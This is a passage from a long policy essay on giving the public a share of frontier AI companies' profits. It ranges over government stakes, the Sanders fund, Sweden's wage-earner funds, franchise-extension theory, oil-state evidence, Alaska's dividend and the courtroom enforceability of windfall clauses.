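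The government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It received a warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. This gives Intel a financial reason to keep the factories, which the government considers important for national security.

The public's benefit is only financial, and it goes to the Treasury, not to citizens. Intel had suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government could gain financially only by selling shares at a profit. Intel got its money sooner and with fewer conditions. The government also gave up its right to a share of unexpectedly high profits from projects supported by an earlier $2.2 billion grant. Like OpenAI's foundation, the government exchanged a claim on exceptional profits for ordinary stock.

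A government can influence a company without owning shares in it. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan kept his job after the two met and Intel agreed to the stake. Trump already had considerable leverage over the company because it needed the grants and the government's goodwill. The leading AI developers have no comparable grants that the government could convert into shares.

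### A regulator that owns what it regulates

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the most common objection to these plans, which is that a government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to regulate it leniently. If a new safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10 percent, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment to each American would fall by about $100. Politicians who supported the rule would have to explain the reduction.

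The United States has already had trouble regulating an industry that it earns money from. Until 2010 one agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected the government's oil and gas revenue and enforced safety rules on offshore drilling. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster that year, the Interior Department broke up the agency to put different officials in charge of revenue and safety. The Sanders bill would similarly have a commission manage the shares while other agencies regulated the companies. But Congress writes the laws for those agencies and would also spend the dividends, so it would still have a conflict of interest.

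The objection is much weaker for small stakes. The federal government already taxes company profits at 21 percent, which gives it a larger financial interest in OpenAI's success than a 5 percent stake would. If that interest doesn't prevent regulation, adding a 5 percent stake probably won't either.

It also matters whether the shares carry votes. A public owner with half the votes can demand safety measures from inside the company, perhaps faster than a regulator could. Non-voting shares would be a poor way to pay the public for accepting less regulation, because they give the owner the same financial reason to avoid costly rules but no extra way to make the company safer.

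Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that a government with so much at stake would make sure the companies never fail. The bill forbids the fund from spending money to rescue an AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from the ordinary budget. With trillions of dollars of public wealth at risk, it would be under heavy pressure to do so.

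### Political use of the votes

The votes attached to public shareholdings in AI companies could also help whoever is in government. A president might use them to reward allies, to influence what chatbots tell voters, or even to take control of the most capable systems. In that last case, public ownership would have moved sole control from a company to a politician.

Sanders's office describes the commission as independent and bipartisan. The president would choose its seven members from lists provided by Congress, with the Senate's consent. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though the courts might not uphold that limit. No more than four members could belong to the same party. The commission would have to publish its votes at least quarterly.

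But the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. If one party held the presidency and both chambers, it would control every step of the selection. For five seats, the leaders would have to consult the senior opposition member of a committee, but they wouldn't have to take the advice. The limit of four members per party is also weaker than it seems, because the other three members could be independents who agreed with the majority.

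A design that spread the votes among several bodies would be harder to capture. For instance, the opposition could fill some seats directly, or a randomly selected assembly of citizens could vote some of the shares. Removing voting rights altogether, as the Intel deal nearly does, also reduces the risk of misuse, but it leaves the public with no control over the company.

### Whether investors and companies would leave

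Investors who expect to lose half of a successful company may put their money elsewhere. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that the Sanders plan would slow innovation. Part of that concern is that further levies might follow the first. The rule on new shares adds to the concern because it charges companies each time they raise capital.

The $200 million threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If a company worth $6 billion had almost reached the threshold, one more large customer would cost its owners $3 billion, so they would be better off turning the customer away. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the windfall clause with rising rates to prevent this kind of jump. The levy could also start at a small percentage and rise as the company grew.

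A company could not easily avoid the levy by moving abroad. Under the bill, a company that moved its legal home would still owe the levy if its former shareholders owned more than half of the new parent, or if it kept its top management and a large part of its business in the United States. This rule would not apply to a company with substantial business in its new home country. Data centres are also hard to move, and many researchers would not want to leave. But new companies could start elsewhere, and the levy would not slow developers in China. The levy would therefore probably do more to discourage new AI companies from starting in America than to drive out those already there.

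The companies' own offers avoid most of these costs. OpenAI's investors would lose about 5 percent of their holdings. They lost more when the company raised money in March, but that time the company received $122 billion in return.

### Buying protection

A company can benefit from giving away its shares. In his summary of the Financial Times story, Sizov reports that OpenAI's offer was meant to secure good relations with the administration and limit political trouble. Anthropic announced its fund while preparing to sell shares to the public, and Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, notes that public hostility to AI was growing.

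If such gifts are insurance against regulation, as Zuckerman suggests, the insurance could be cheap. Investors who see a 20 percent chance of a levy that takes half of their shares can expect to keep 90 percent of their company on average. If giving away 5 percent reduces that chance to 10 percent, they can still expect to keep about 90 percent, so the gift costs them nothing. Any larger reduction leaves them better off.

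The public may be happy to accept $43 billion for dropping a levy that was unlikely to pass. But the bargain would be bad if the public also gave up safety rules or a say in how companies use AI, since nobody has set a price for those. The government should therefore refuse any deal that exchanges shares for lighter regulation, and publish the terms of any deal it accepts so that voters can check. A company that only wants to share its wealth would lose nothing from these conditions.

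OpenAI's protection is not guaranteed either. A gift to one administration cannot stop a later Congress from passing a levy, and a president who has received 5 percent might ask for more. Politicians might see the gift as a sign that the company will pay under pressure. Requiring rivals to give similar stakes would at least keep OpenAI from falling behind them, which may be why it included that condition.

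### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden nearly used company profits to build collective ownership on a large scale. From the 1950s its main trade union confederation, LO, negotiated similar pay for similar work, regardless of how profitable a company was. Workers at the most profitable companies therefore asked for less than they could have got, and the owners kept the difference. In 1975 the LO economist Rudolf Meidner and two colleagues proposed returning the difference to workers as shares.

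Under the plan, larger companies would issue new shares each year worth 20 percent of their profits and give them to funds run by the unions. The money would stay in the company, so investment would not have to fall. If a company's annual profit equals 10 percent of its market value, the new shares are worth 2 percent of that value. This divides the private owners' stake by 1.02 each year, so the funds would own half of the company after about 35 years. If annual profit equals 20 percent of market value, it would take about 18 years. No worker would own shares personally or receive a dividend.

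LO adopted the plan in 1976. Business groups saw it as the gradual abolition of private ownership, and the Social Democrats, the unions' political allies, were never fully convinced. They lost that year's election after four decades in government, although a dispute over nuclear power also hurt them. They returned to office in 1982 with a much weaker version of the plan. On 4 October 1983 about 75,000 people joined a march against it in Stockholm organised by business owners. When parliament debated the law that December, a photographer caught the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse about the funds he was supposed to be defending.

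The law created five regional funds whose boards the government appointed. Companies paid in cash, through a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge, and the funds used the money to buy existing shares on the stock market. Each fund could hold at most 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, so the five together could not hold a majority. Payments into the funds ended in 1990, as the law required, and by then they owned only a few percent of the Swedish stock market. A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election and abolished the funds, and much of the money later went to research foundations.

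The funds had strong opponents and few people who would miss them. They passed some of their returns to the national pension system, but no Swede received a payment that would stop if the funds closed. The Sanders plan might keep more public support, because voters who get $1,000 a year have a reason to defend its source. This depends on Congress sending the money to individuals.

Meidner's gradual method would solve some of the problems with a sudden 50 percent levy. Owners would not lose half of their company overnight when it crossed a threshold, and investors could plan for the change. But the method relies on current profits, so a company like OpenAI would give no shares while it was losing money, and a developer could become dominant long before the public owned enough shares to influence it. A levy on AI companies could instead take a fixed 2 or 3 percent in new shares each year, whether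 or not they made a profit.

Sweden's unions represented most of the country's workers and could have shut down its factories, and their allies were in government for much of this period. They still got only a small, temporary version of what they had asked for. If the public waited to ask for shares until companies no longer needed its labour, it would be bargaining from a much weaker position.

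## Whether income can replace the bargaining power of labour

Suppose an AI company keeps its promise to pay the public every year, and people can live comfortably without working. Employers, armies and tax offices would no longer need them. Whether they could keep the payments coming, or win a say in how the company uses its systems, would depend on how much political power comes with an income.

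Economists have studied the same trade-off between income and power in nineteenth-century Europe, where elites who feared the poor could have offered them money but often gave them the vote instead.

### Why a promise of money was not enough

Britain's ruling class widened the electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although poorer voters were likely to raise its taxes. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise*, argue that the elite extended the vote to prevent a revolution. The poor would not have believed a promise of money, because the elite could have stopped paying once the danger had passed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded the two economists and Simon Johnson that year's Nobel prize in economics, cites this commitment problem as a reason harmful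 institutions last.

In the model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. A slump or a lost war sometimes makes revolt possible, but at other times the poor are too disorganised. Each year has four steps:

1. Everyone learns whether a revolt is possible.
2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it doesn't, it sets the tax rate itself. The government pays all tax revenue back in equal amounts, so taxes move money from rich to poor.
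3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth and leaves the rich with nothing.
4. If the poor have the vote, they set the tax rate, both this year and in every later year.

An elite that still rules has no reason to pay transfers in years when the poor could not revolt, and the poor know this. So during a crisis, they can count on transfers only for that year and for later years in which they could revolt again.

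Let y be what a poor household earns in a year, and T the most it could gain from taxes and transfers. q is the chance that revolt is possible in any given year, and β is how much people value next year's income compared with this year's. R is the yearly income a poor household would have after a revolt. In simplified notation, transfers without the vote can prevent a revolt if

y + T × (1 − β + βq) ≥ R

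The expression in brackets is the share of the transfers that the poor can rely on. The current year makes up 1 − β of the total value and later years make up β, but the poor receive transfers in only a fraction q of the later years. With the vote they would receive T every year, so the condition would be y + T ≥ R.

Suppose four-fifths of households are poor and earn 20 each, and the rest are rich and earn 120 each, so the average is 40. Taxes can take at most half of all income, because at higher rates people would switch to work that the government can't tax. At that rate a poor household keeps 10 of its earnings and receives 20 back, so it ends up with 30 and T is 10. A revolt would destroy 46 percent of the country's wealth and leave each poor household with 27. People value income next year at 90 percent of the same amount this year.

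| What a poor household can expect during a crisis | Average yearly income |
|---|---|
| No concession and no revolt | 20 |
| Largest transfers, if revolt is possible in 1 year out of 10 | 21.9 |
| Revolt | 27 |
| Largest transfers, if revolt is possible in 8 years out of 10 | 28.2 |
| The vote | 30 |

When revolt is possible in only one year out of ten, even the largest transfers are worth less to the poor than a revolt. The elite has to give them the vote, which lowers a rich household's income from 120 to 80 but saves it from losing everything. When revolt is possible in eight years out of ten, the poor can rely on the transfers, and the elite stays in power. In this example, the dividing line between giving the vote and keeping power is two years out of three.

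Surprisingly, workers win money when they pose a frequent threat, but political power when they pose only an occasional one. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century but became a democracy only in 1919. Britain and France had weaker labour movements but gave more people the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson issued a correction to *Why did the West Extend the Franchise* in 2018. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) reports that the correction concerns the proposition containing this result. The poor might, however, accept a transfer now if they expect to win the vote in the next crisis. In the example with a rare threat, doing so would be worth 25.7 a year to them, still less than they could get by revolting.

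### How well the history fits

Unrest came before each of Britain's reforms. The Hyde Park riots of 1866, for instance, preceded an act that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Fear of revolution also seems to have spread between countries. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

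Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, as saying that its principle was to prevent the need for revolution, but this well-known piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, traces the quotation to two separate statements and argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a drastic change to the electoral system, such as votes for all men, not an uprising.

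A broader test gives the theory only limited support. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) examined 270 moves toward democracy between 1800 and 2015. Depending on how he defined democracy, popular unrest came before 75 to 84 percent of them. But only about 5 percent probably fit the full theory, in which an elite shares power to guarantee future transfers. South Africa in 1994 is the clearest example. In other cases, protesters often overthrew the ruler before any reform or were angry about something other than inequality.

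Treisman attributes about three-quarters of the transitions to democracy he studied partly to rulers' mistakes. Pinochet, for example, called a plebiscite he was sure he would win. Between 12 and 24 percent of the transitions fit the pattern of a compromise between deadlocked groups, such as the Uruguayan pact of 1984.

Rulers have therefore seldom sold their power the way the model describes. But their mistakes were dangerous because a crowd, an army or a rival could exploit them. A controller protected by loyal machines could survive many more mistakes, and good advice from AI might prevent some.

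### What the model predicts for a windfall clause

A windfall clause promises transfers but does not change who holds power, so in the model it is only as reliable as the threat of revolt behind it. In the example, the elite makes concessions because a revolt would raise a poor household's income from 20 to 27. If automated police and drones made a revolt so destructive that only 30 percent of the country's wealth survived, it would leave each poor household with 15, so nobody would revolt and the elite would offer nothing. AI would have this effect whenever it made revolt worse for the poor than doing nothing, even if revolt remained possible.

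AI would also reduce wages, which would give people less to lose by revolting. If a poor household's earnings fell from 20 to 5 and the owners of AI collected the difference, a revolt that left the household with 15 would be attractive again. A controller who faced that threat every year could prevent a revolt by paying each poor household 10 a year. This is the calming effect that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped windfall payments would have. But if better drones reduced the household's income after a revolt to 8, a payment of 3 would be enough, and if they reduced it to 5, the controller could stop paying altogether. A contract might still require a payment of 10, but the controller could break it without fear of a revolt.

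People who will soon lose their leverage are in the same position as the poor who can revolt only occasionally. They should ask for lasting power while they can still get it, because they won't be able to defend a promise of income later. The controller is also likely to demand the least in return for sharing power while people still have that leverage.

Political power might not last either. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back once people have it, because excluding them becomes too hard after political parties have formed. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup in 1851. If AI made it easy to exclude people, the right to vote could become as insecure as payments.

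### Where the comparison may fail

Unlike the nineteenth-century elites, an AI company does not control the state. People in democracies already have the vote, and a company that stopped paying would face courts, tax officials and police. As long as those institutions work and answer to voters, people can enforce the payments without threatening a revolt. The model applies much more directly if the AI is controlled by a government, or by a company that a government cannot restrain.

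Controllers may also care about legitimacy, or want to be decent. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women gained the vote mostly because attitudes had changed, and that the suffragettes never posed a serious threat of revolution. They add that votes for women redistributed little money from rich to poor, so this reform cost the elite less. This suggests that an enormously rich AI controller might keep paying to protect its reputation, because it would hardly notice the expense, but that it would have much more to lose by sharing control.

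The public might also act before it loses its leverage. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual human disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes or riots while companies and governments still need many people, and this unrest could force concessions or slow the technology.

### Two arguments that income will not be enough

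*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that societies serve people's interests because people influence them in two ways. They do so openly by voting, protesting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly because governments and companies depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues think the indirect influence may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because no society has yet had to do without it.

A guaranteed income would not restore labour's bargaining power. The paper describes "relative disempowerment", in which people grow richer through dividends or a basic income but lose influence over the economy. Consumer spending now makes up about 70 percent of the United States economy, so companies mostly produce what households want. If household income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, people would be better off, but their share of all income would fall to a tenth of what it had been.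 Most production would serve other purposes, such as building computing infrastructure. In a worse version, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and even basic goods would become too expensive.

Governments might not correct this, because richer companies would have more political influence and because holding back AI could leave a country behind its rivals.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies similar reasoning to public services. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has little financial reason to fund schools.

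One suggestion is to watch where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in OECD countries in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to rely on AI companies as heavily as these two rely on oil, it would be a sign that they needed their citizens less.

Drago and Laine doubt that governments would fund a generous basic income, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for it could fall behind its competitors. They also don't think great abundance would solve the problem, since greed and competition have no natural stopping point. In The Intelligence Curse, they tell readers to worry about the stability of "any arrangement where you have no power".

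Both arguments may overstate how many people would lose influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that power could pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials, but sees little reason why that group would lose power too, as long as its AI systems do what it wants. If so, it matters a great deal whether the public belongs to the group that instructs the AI systems or only receives money from it. Even ownership might not be enough. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputes that humanity could stay in charge as investors who own the capital but contribute little.

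### What people could do with dividends and shares

People with a secure income could defend themselves to some extent by hiring lawyers, supporting candidates, paying journalists and buying computing power. If 342 million Americans each received $1,000 a year and gave 1 percent of it to a campaign for public control of AI, they would raise about $3.4 billion a year, more than three-quarters of total spending on federal lobbying in 2024.

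But a company with an annual profit of $5 trillion could match the campaign's spending with less than a tenth of a percent of its profit. It could also decide how to spend its money in one meeting, while the campaign would have to persuade millions of people to contribute, each of whom would benefit from a victory whether or not they paid. Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out this problem by assuming that people who stay out of a revolt get none of the proceeds.

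Computing power might be more useful than cash. A citizens' group with good AI could check a company's accounts, draft laws or prepare a case that now requires a large law firm. This is partly why Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely, with systems that serve individual users. Their approach would work much better with several independent suppliers, since a single controller could refuse to sell to its opponents or give them a weaker model.

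Voting shares give people a more direct form of power. A shareholder doesn't need to be useful to the company to vote, and a public fund with half the votes, as in the Sanders bill, could help choose the directors. But many people already own shares without having much say. *The Shareholder Democracy Lie*, published by ECGI, a corporate governance institute, notes that three asset managers are together the largest shareholder in almost every S&P 500 company. Savers receive the returns, but the managers control most of the votes, often with advice from a few specialist firms.

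Governments can also weaken shareholders' rights. According to *Corporate Disenfranchisement* (2026), Texas adopted a million-dollar ownership threshold in 2025 for investors who want to put a proposal to a shareholder vote. In the same year the federal regulator stopped deciding which proposals companies must allow. Someone who received a few thousand dollars' worth of AI shares could vote on other people's proposals but might have no practical way to make one.

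Shares may be most useful politically if they pay personal dividends, because millions of voters would then have a reason to defend them, which they never had with Sweden's wage-earner funds. Wide ownership may also make later confiscation harder. But people who vote to protect a dividend may not care who controls the company.

### Evidence from oil states

Governments that live on oil revenue are the closest existing parallel to a controller that lives on AI profits. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he reviews later research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption.

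Haber and Menaldo (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism*. They asked whether countries became less democratic as they came to depend more on oil or minerals, and found no such link. In the published version (2011), they argue that earlier studies covered too few years and did not account for lasting differences between countries. For instance, a weak state might keep a country from developing other industries and from becoming a democracy, which would make it look as if oil had caused the dictatorship. Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of any such difference that stays constant.

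Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined this analysis, which uses data from as early as 1800. They argue that oil began to obstruct democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue that had previously gone to foreign companies. If they are right, combining two centuries of data hides the effect, and the effect depends on who receives the money, not on how much oil a country has.

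The dispute leaves the size of the effect uncertain. After full automation, a government might also need its citizens even less than oil states do, since oil states still need engineers, soldiers and police.

Oil money can also lead to very different lives under similar governments. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

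Eibl and Hertog expect rulers with oil money to keep most of it unless sharing helps them stay in power. Oman's sultan took over in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the south, so he had a strong reason to win people's support. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of Germany, where the threat of unrest led to better services but not democracy. It also suggests that a controller who never faced such a threat might be less generous.

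### Norway and Alaska

Norway's oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. It pays no personal dividends. Parliament decides how much of the money to spend through the ordinary budget, and voters can replace its members at elections.

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and the order seems to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Masi et al. (2024) similarly report that resource income weakens a government's ability to raise taxes, except where political institutions limit the power of the executive. Both findings support setting up shared governance before the windfall arrives. But Norway's government still gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than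 oil, and it needs its citizens' work, which gives them leverage beyond their votes.

Alaska is a closer parallel because it abolished its income tax in 1980 and has long relied largely on oil revenue. Its Permanent Fund, created by a constitutional amendment in 1976, invests part of that revenue, and the state pays residents a yearly dividend. For more than three decades, a formula in state law set the amount. In 2016, during a budget crisis, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. The legislature did not override the veto, and each resident received $1,022. Walker said the cut was necessary to protect future dividends, according to the Associated Press (2017).

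State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to reserve the fund's income for dividends, free from a yearly veto. In *Wielechowski v. Alaska* (Justia, 2017), the state's supreme court disagreed, ruling that the dividend had to go through the normal budget process, in which the legislature can reduce it and the governor can veto it.

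Alaskans therefore lost half of a popular payment even though they lived in a working democracy and almost every voter received it. They could still respond at the next election. Walker gave up his campaign for a second term in October 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising full dividends and repayment of the money the state had withheld. The legislature did not agree and continued to set the dividend through the budget, so the vote preserved the dividend without guaranteeing its size.

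*Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's veto of half of Permanent Fund dividend* reports that after the ruling, Wielechowski called for adding the old formula to the state constitution. That would protect the dividend from future vetoes, but the legislature would first have to approve the change and give up its control over the money.

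## Enforcing the promise in court

Alaskans lost their case because the state could change the dividend through its ordinary budget. A contract can offer more protection, since one side can't normally rewrite it alone. But even if an AI firm has signed a windfall clause and obeys the courts, the distributor, the body the firm has promised to pay, would still have to show that the directors had the authority to make the promise, that it was legally binding and that the firm owes a particular sum.

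### Whether directors may give the money away

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, allows companies to donate to charity, and even a benefit as vague as goodwill can justify a gift. Giving away hundreds of billions of dollars seems hard to reconcile with directors' duty to act in the company's best interests, but Delaware judges rarely second-guess directors. Under the business judgment rule, a court won't overturn a decision just because it turned out badly, as long as the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the result.

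The gift must also be reasonable in size. Delaware courts have used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. In one case, shareholders challenged Occidental Petroleum's gift to a museum named after its chairman, Armand Hammer. One side put the gift at 7 percent of the company's net income and the other at 15 to 17 percent. The courts approved a settlement that included the gift without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had cancelled a company's donation.

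Under the illustrative rates in *The Windfall Clause*, a firm would owe more than 10 percent of its profit only if it earned above roughly 1.9 percent of gross world product, or about $2.2 trillion in 2025. For payments beyond that, the paper argues that a court should consider what the promise was likely to cost when the directors made it. It compares the promise to stock options. In 2005, when investors valued all of Facebook at $100 million, the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options on its shares. He made more than $5.3 billion before tax when he used them in 2012 and 2013. That would have been absurd pay for 2005, but the options were worth far less when the company granted them.

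The comparison with stock options works only while a windfall is unlikely. Options are expensive to grant if the share price is almost sure to rise, and a windfall clause becomes more expensive to sign as a huge profit becomes more likely. In the earlier examples, the expected cost was about $1.1 billion for a firm in 2019 but $1 trillion for one with a 30 percent chance of success within five years. Goodwill and easier hiring might justify the smaller sum but hardly the larger one. The business judgment rule would still give careful directors some protection, because courts applying it look mainly at how directors reached a decision, but it does not cover a gift so large that no sensible businessperson would approve it.

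Directors could reduce this risk by asking shareholders to approve the promise, as Anthropic planned to do for its fund. Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, so their directors have more freedom to put a public purpose ahead of profit. English law is even more permissive. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a forum post on how the clause would work under English law, directors need only do what they honestly believe will promote the company's success. A court would intervene only if they acted in bad faith or made a decision no reasonable director could have made.

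Shareholders who object usually have three years to sue in Delaware, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this period starts when the firm signs, not when it pays. They cite a dispute over a ten-year contract to charter ships, in which the judge treated each payment as a legal obligation, not a new wrong.

Even shareholders who sued in time might not be able to stop the payments if the distributor were innocent, because courts protect an innocent party's contract rights. During the takeover battle for Revlon in the 1980s, a Delaware court blocked a friendly bidder's contract rights, which the bidder and Revlon had designed to shut out a rival. A court might give equally little protection to a distributor run by the firm's own directors.

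### Whether the promise is binding

A promise of a gift is usually not a contract, because courts look for consideration, something that each side gives or promises in exchange. To provide this, the distributor could promise to publicise the firm's generosity or to set up programmes for spending the money. English courts accept almost anything of value, however lopsided the exchange. An English firm could also sign a deed, a formal document that binds it without consideration.

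American courts can also enforce a promise through promissory estoppel, which applies when the promiser should have expected someone to rely on the promise, someone did, and only enforcement would avoid an injustice. For pledges to charity, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, does not require proof that anyone relied on them. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two. The university can collect the rest from the estate because it continued its fundraising campaign.

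A signed exchange is still safer than a pledge, because the *Restatement* is not itself law, and California and New York require evidence that somebody acted on the pledge. A distributor that had hired staff or persuaded other firms to sign could probably provide that evidence. But under estoppel a court can limit the award, so the distributor might recover only its expenses and not $488 billion.

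Neither method helps if the firm has promised nothing to an outsider. With Anthropic's planned fund, for example, no independent body would have a contract to enforce.

### Claiming a debt or proving a loss

Once the firm has earned the profit, the distributor has a fairly simple case. The formula turns the firm's accounts into a definite sum, and the distributor sues for it as an agreed debt. It must prove that the firm earned the profit and has not paid, but it need not prove that it suffered any harm. Courts often handle such claims. Georgiou, in *Making Contract-Breakers Pay*, reports that 79 percent of civil claims issued in England's county and magistrates' courts between 2015 and 2022 were for specified sums.

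A court might refuse to enforce even a debt claim. In *White & Carter v McGregor* (1961), a company that sold advertising space on litter bins went ahead with a three-year contract after the customer, a garage, had cancelled. It sued for the full price and won. But one of the judges, Lord Reid, suggested that a court could refuse a remedy to a claimant with no legitimate interest in it. Georgiou argues that this principle governs every contractual promise to pay money, including payments for breaking a contract. The principle should pose little risk to a distributor, since it exists to collect the money.

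The debt arises only when the firm makes the profit, though, and a firm that wants to avoid paying will probably act sooner. Suppose it breaks the contract by selling its most promising system two years before the windfall. The distributor must then sue for damages and prove its loss, which is a chance of future payments. An English court can put a value on a chance, but it will award nothing if it considers the chance "remote speculation". The loss must also be one that both sides, when they signed, could have foreseen as a reasonably likely result of a breach.

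For the firm with a 30 percent chance of success within five years, the expected payments are worth about $1 trillion. If the judge put the chance at 1 percent, damages would be about $33 billion, and the firm would save about $967 billion by breaking its promise. *England & Wales & Windfalls* advises developers outside England not to choose English law for the contract, on the grounds that the remedies are too weak.

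Judges are probably less likely to dismiss the idea of an AI windfall than they were a few years ago. But the distributor would still have to show that this particular firm could have earned more than any company in history, and most of the evidence would be in the firm's files.

One possible solution is a "basis clause", in which both sides state in the contract that a windfall is a realistic prospect. English courts can hold parties to such statements, so the firm could not later dismiss the windfall as speculation. However, English law will not enforce a payment for breach that is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. A judge might therefore strike out the clause as a penalty if it exposed the firm to billions of pounds in damages when the distributor had given almost nothing in return. This worry may be exaggerated, because a basis clause does not fix a sum. But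 without a fixed sum, the clause would do little good if the judge thought the chance of a windfall was tiny.

The contract could instead leave the valuation to a panel of experts, whose decisions English courts rarely set aside. But in late 2026 forecasters still disagreed by a decade or more about when full automation would arrive, and the firm would want sceptics on the panel. It would also know more about its own systems than the experts did, so it could break the promise whenever it expected them to set the damages too low. A better contract would avoid forecasts, for example by entitling the distributor to a fixed share of the price if the firm ever sold its AI.

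A court can also order a firm to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. English courts mostly do this when money would be a poor substitute, as it can be for land or for shares in a private company, so they are more likely to enforce a promise of special shares this way than a promise of cash. The Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* allows shares with full, limited or no voting powers. The firm could issue special shares on the day it signs, whose rights to income grow with its profits. The distributor would then already own the shares and would not need a court to make the firm issue them.

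### A $12 billion clause that failed

A simpler idea is a contract term that makes the firm owe a large sum, say $500 billion, if it breaks its promise. A dispute over the sale of Twitter shows how such a term can fail.

In April 2022 Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, well above the market price. *Merger Remedies Unbound* (Aggarwal, Choi and Min, 2025) puts the premium promised to shareholders at $12 billion. If Musk broke the agreement, Twitter could claim that premium as damages. Musk tried to withdraw in July, Twitter sued, and he completed the purchase in October. Luigi Crispo, who owned 5,500 Twitter shares, had also sued. He later asked for $3 million in fees for helping to save the deal.

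Kathaleen McCormick, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, refused to award Crispo the fees. He could have them only if his claim had been sound when he filed it. In *Luigi Crispo v. Elon R. Musk*, McCormick (2023) held that it was not, because Crispo was not a party to the agreement and either had no right to enforce it or did not have that right yet.

She also rejected the lost-premium term. Musk would have paid the shareholders directly, so Twitter had never expected to receive the premium and could not claim to have lost it. Making Musk pay it to Twitter anyway would be a penalty, which contract law does not allow. This left no one able to recover the $12 billion the shareholders stood to lose, because they could not sue and Twitter, which could, had no recognised loss.

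Chan and Petrin argue in *Lost-Premium Damages in M&A* that this was a mistake, and that McCormick could have rejected Crispo's request without deciding the point. In their view, the premium is the best measure of what the company would have lost, because Twitter made the deal to get its shareholders a good price. They add that if Musk had bought Twitter's assets instead of its shares, the money would have passed through the company, which could then have claimed all of it.

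A windfall clause should make the firm pay the distributor, which can then share out the money. If the firm stops paying, the distributor has a loss of its own to sue over. Suppose the firm instead promises a charity that it will send $49 a year directly to every person on Earth. The charity loses nothing when the payments stop, and the people who lose money may have no right to sue.

The regular payments under a windfall clause are not penalties, because the firm owes them for earning a profit, not for breaking a promise. The $500 billion owed for breaking the promise might be a penalty. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum if it was a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to calculate. Since the entire promise had an expected cost of only about $1.1 billion in the 2019 example, a judge could easily find $500 billion excessive.

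Delaware's legislature reversed McCormick's ruling on lost premiums within a year, but only for mergers. Since August 2024, merging companies have been able to agree on penalties, which under the Delaware Code (2025) may include the shareholders' lost premium. Shareholders can also appoint one representative to enforce the agreement for all of them. The old rule still applies to windfall clauses, though legislators could make a similar exception for such clauses. Aggarwal and colleagues approve of allowing lost premiums but warn that unlimited penalties could help managers at their shareholders' expense and harm people outside the deal.

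### Moving the profits out of reach

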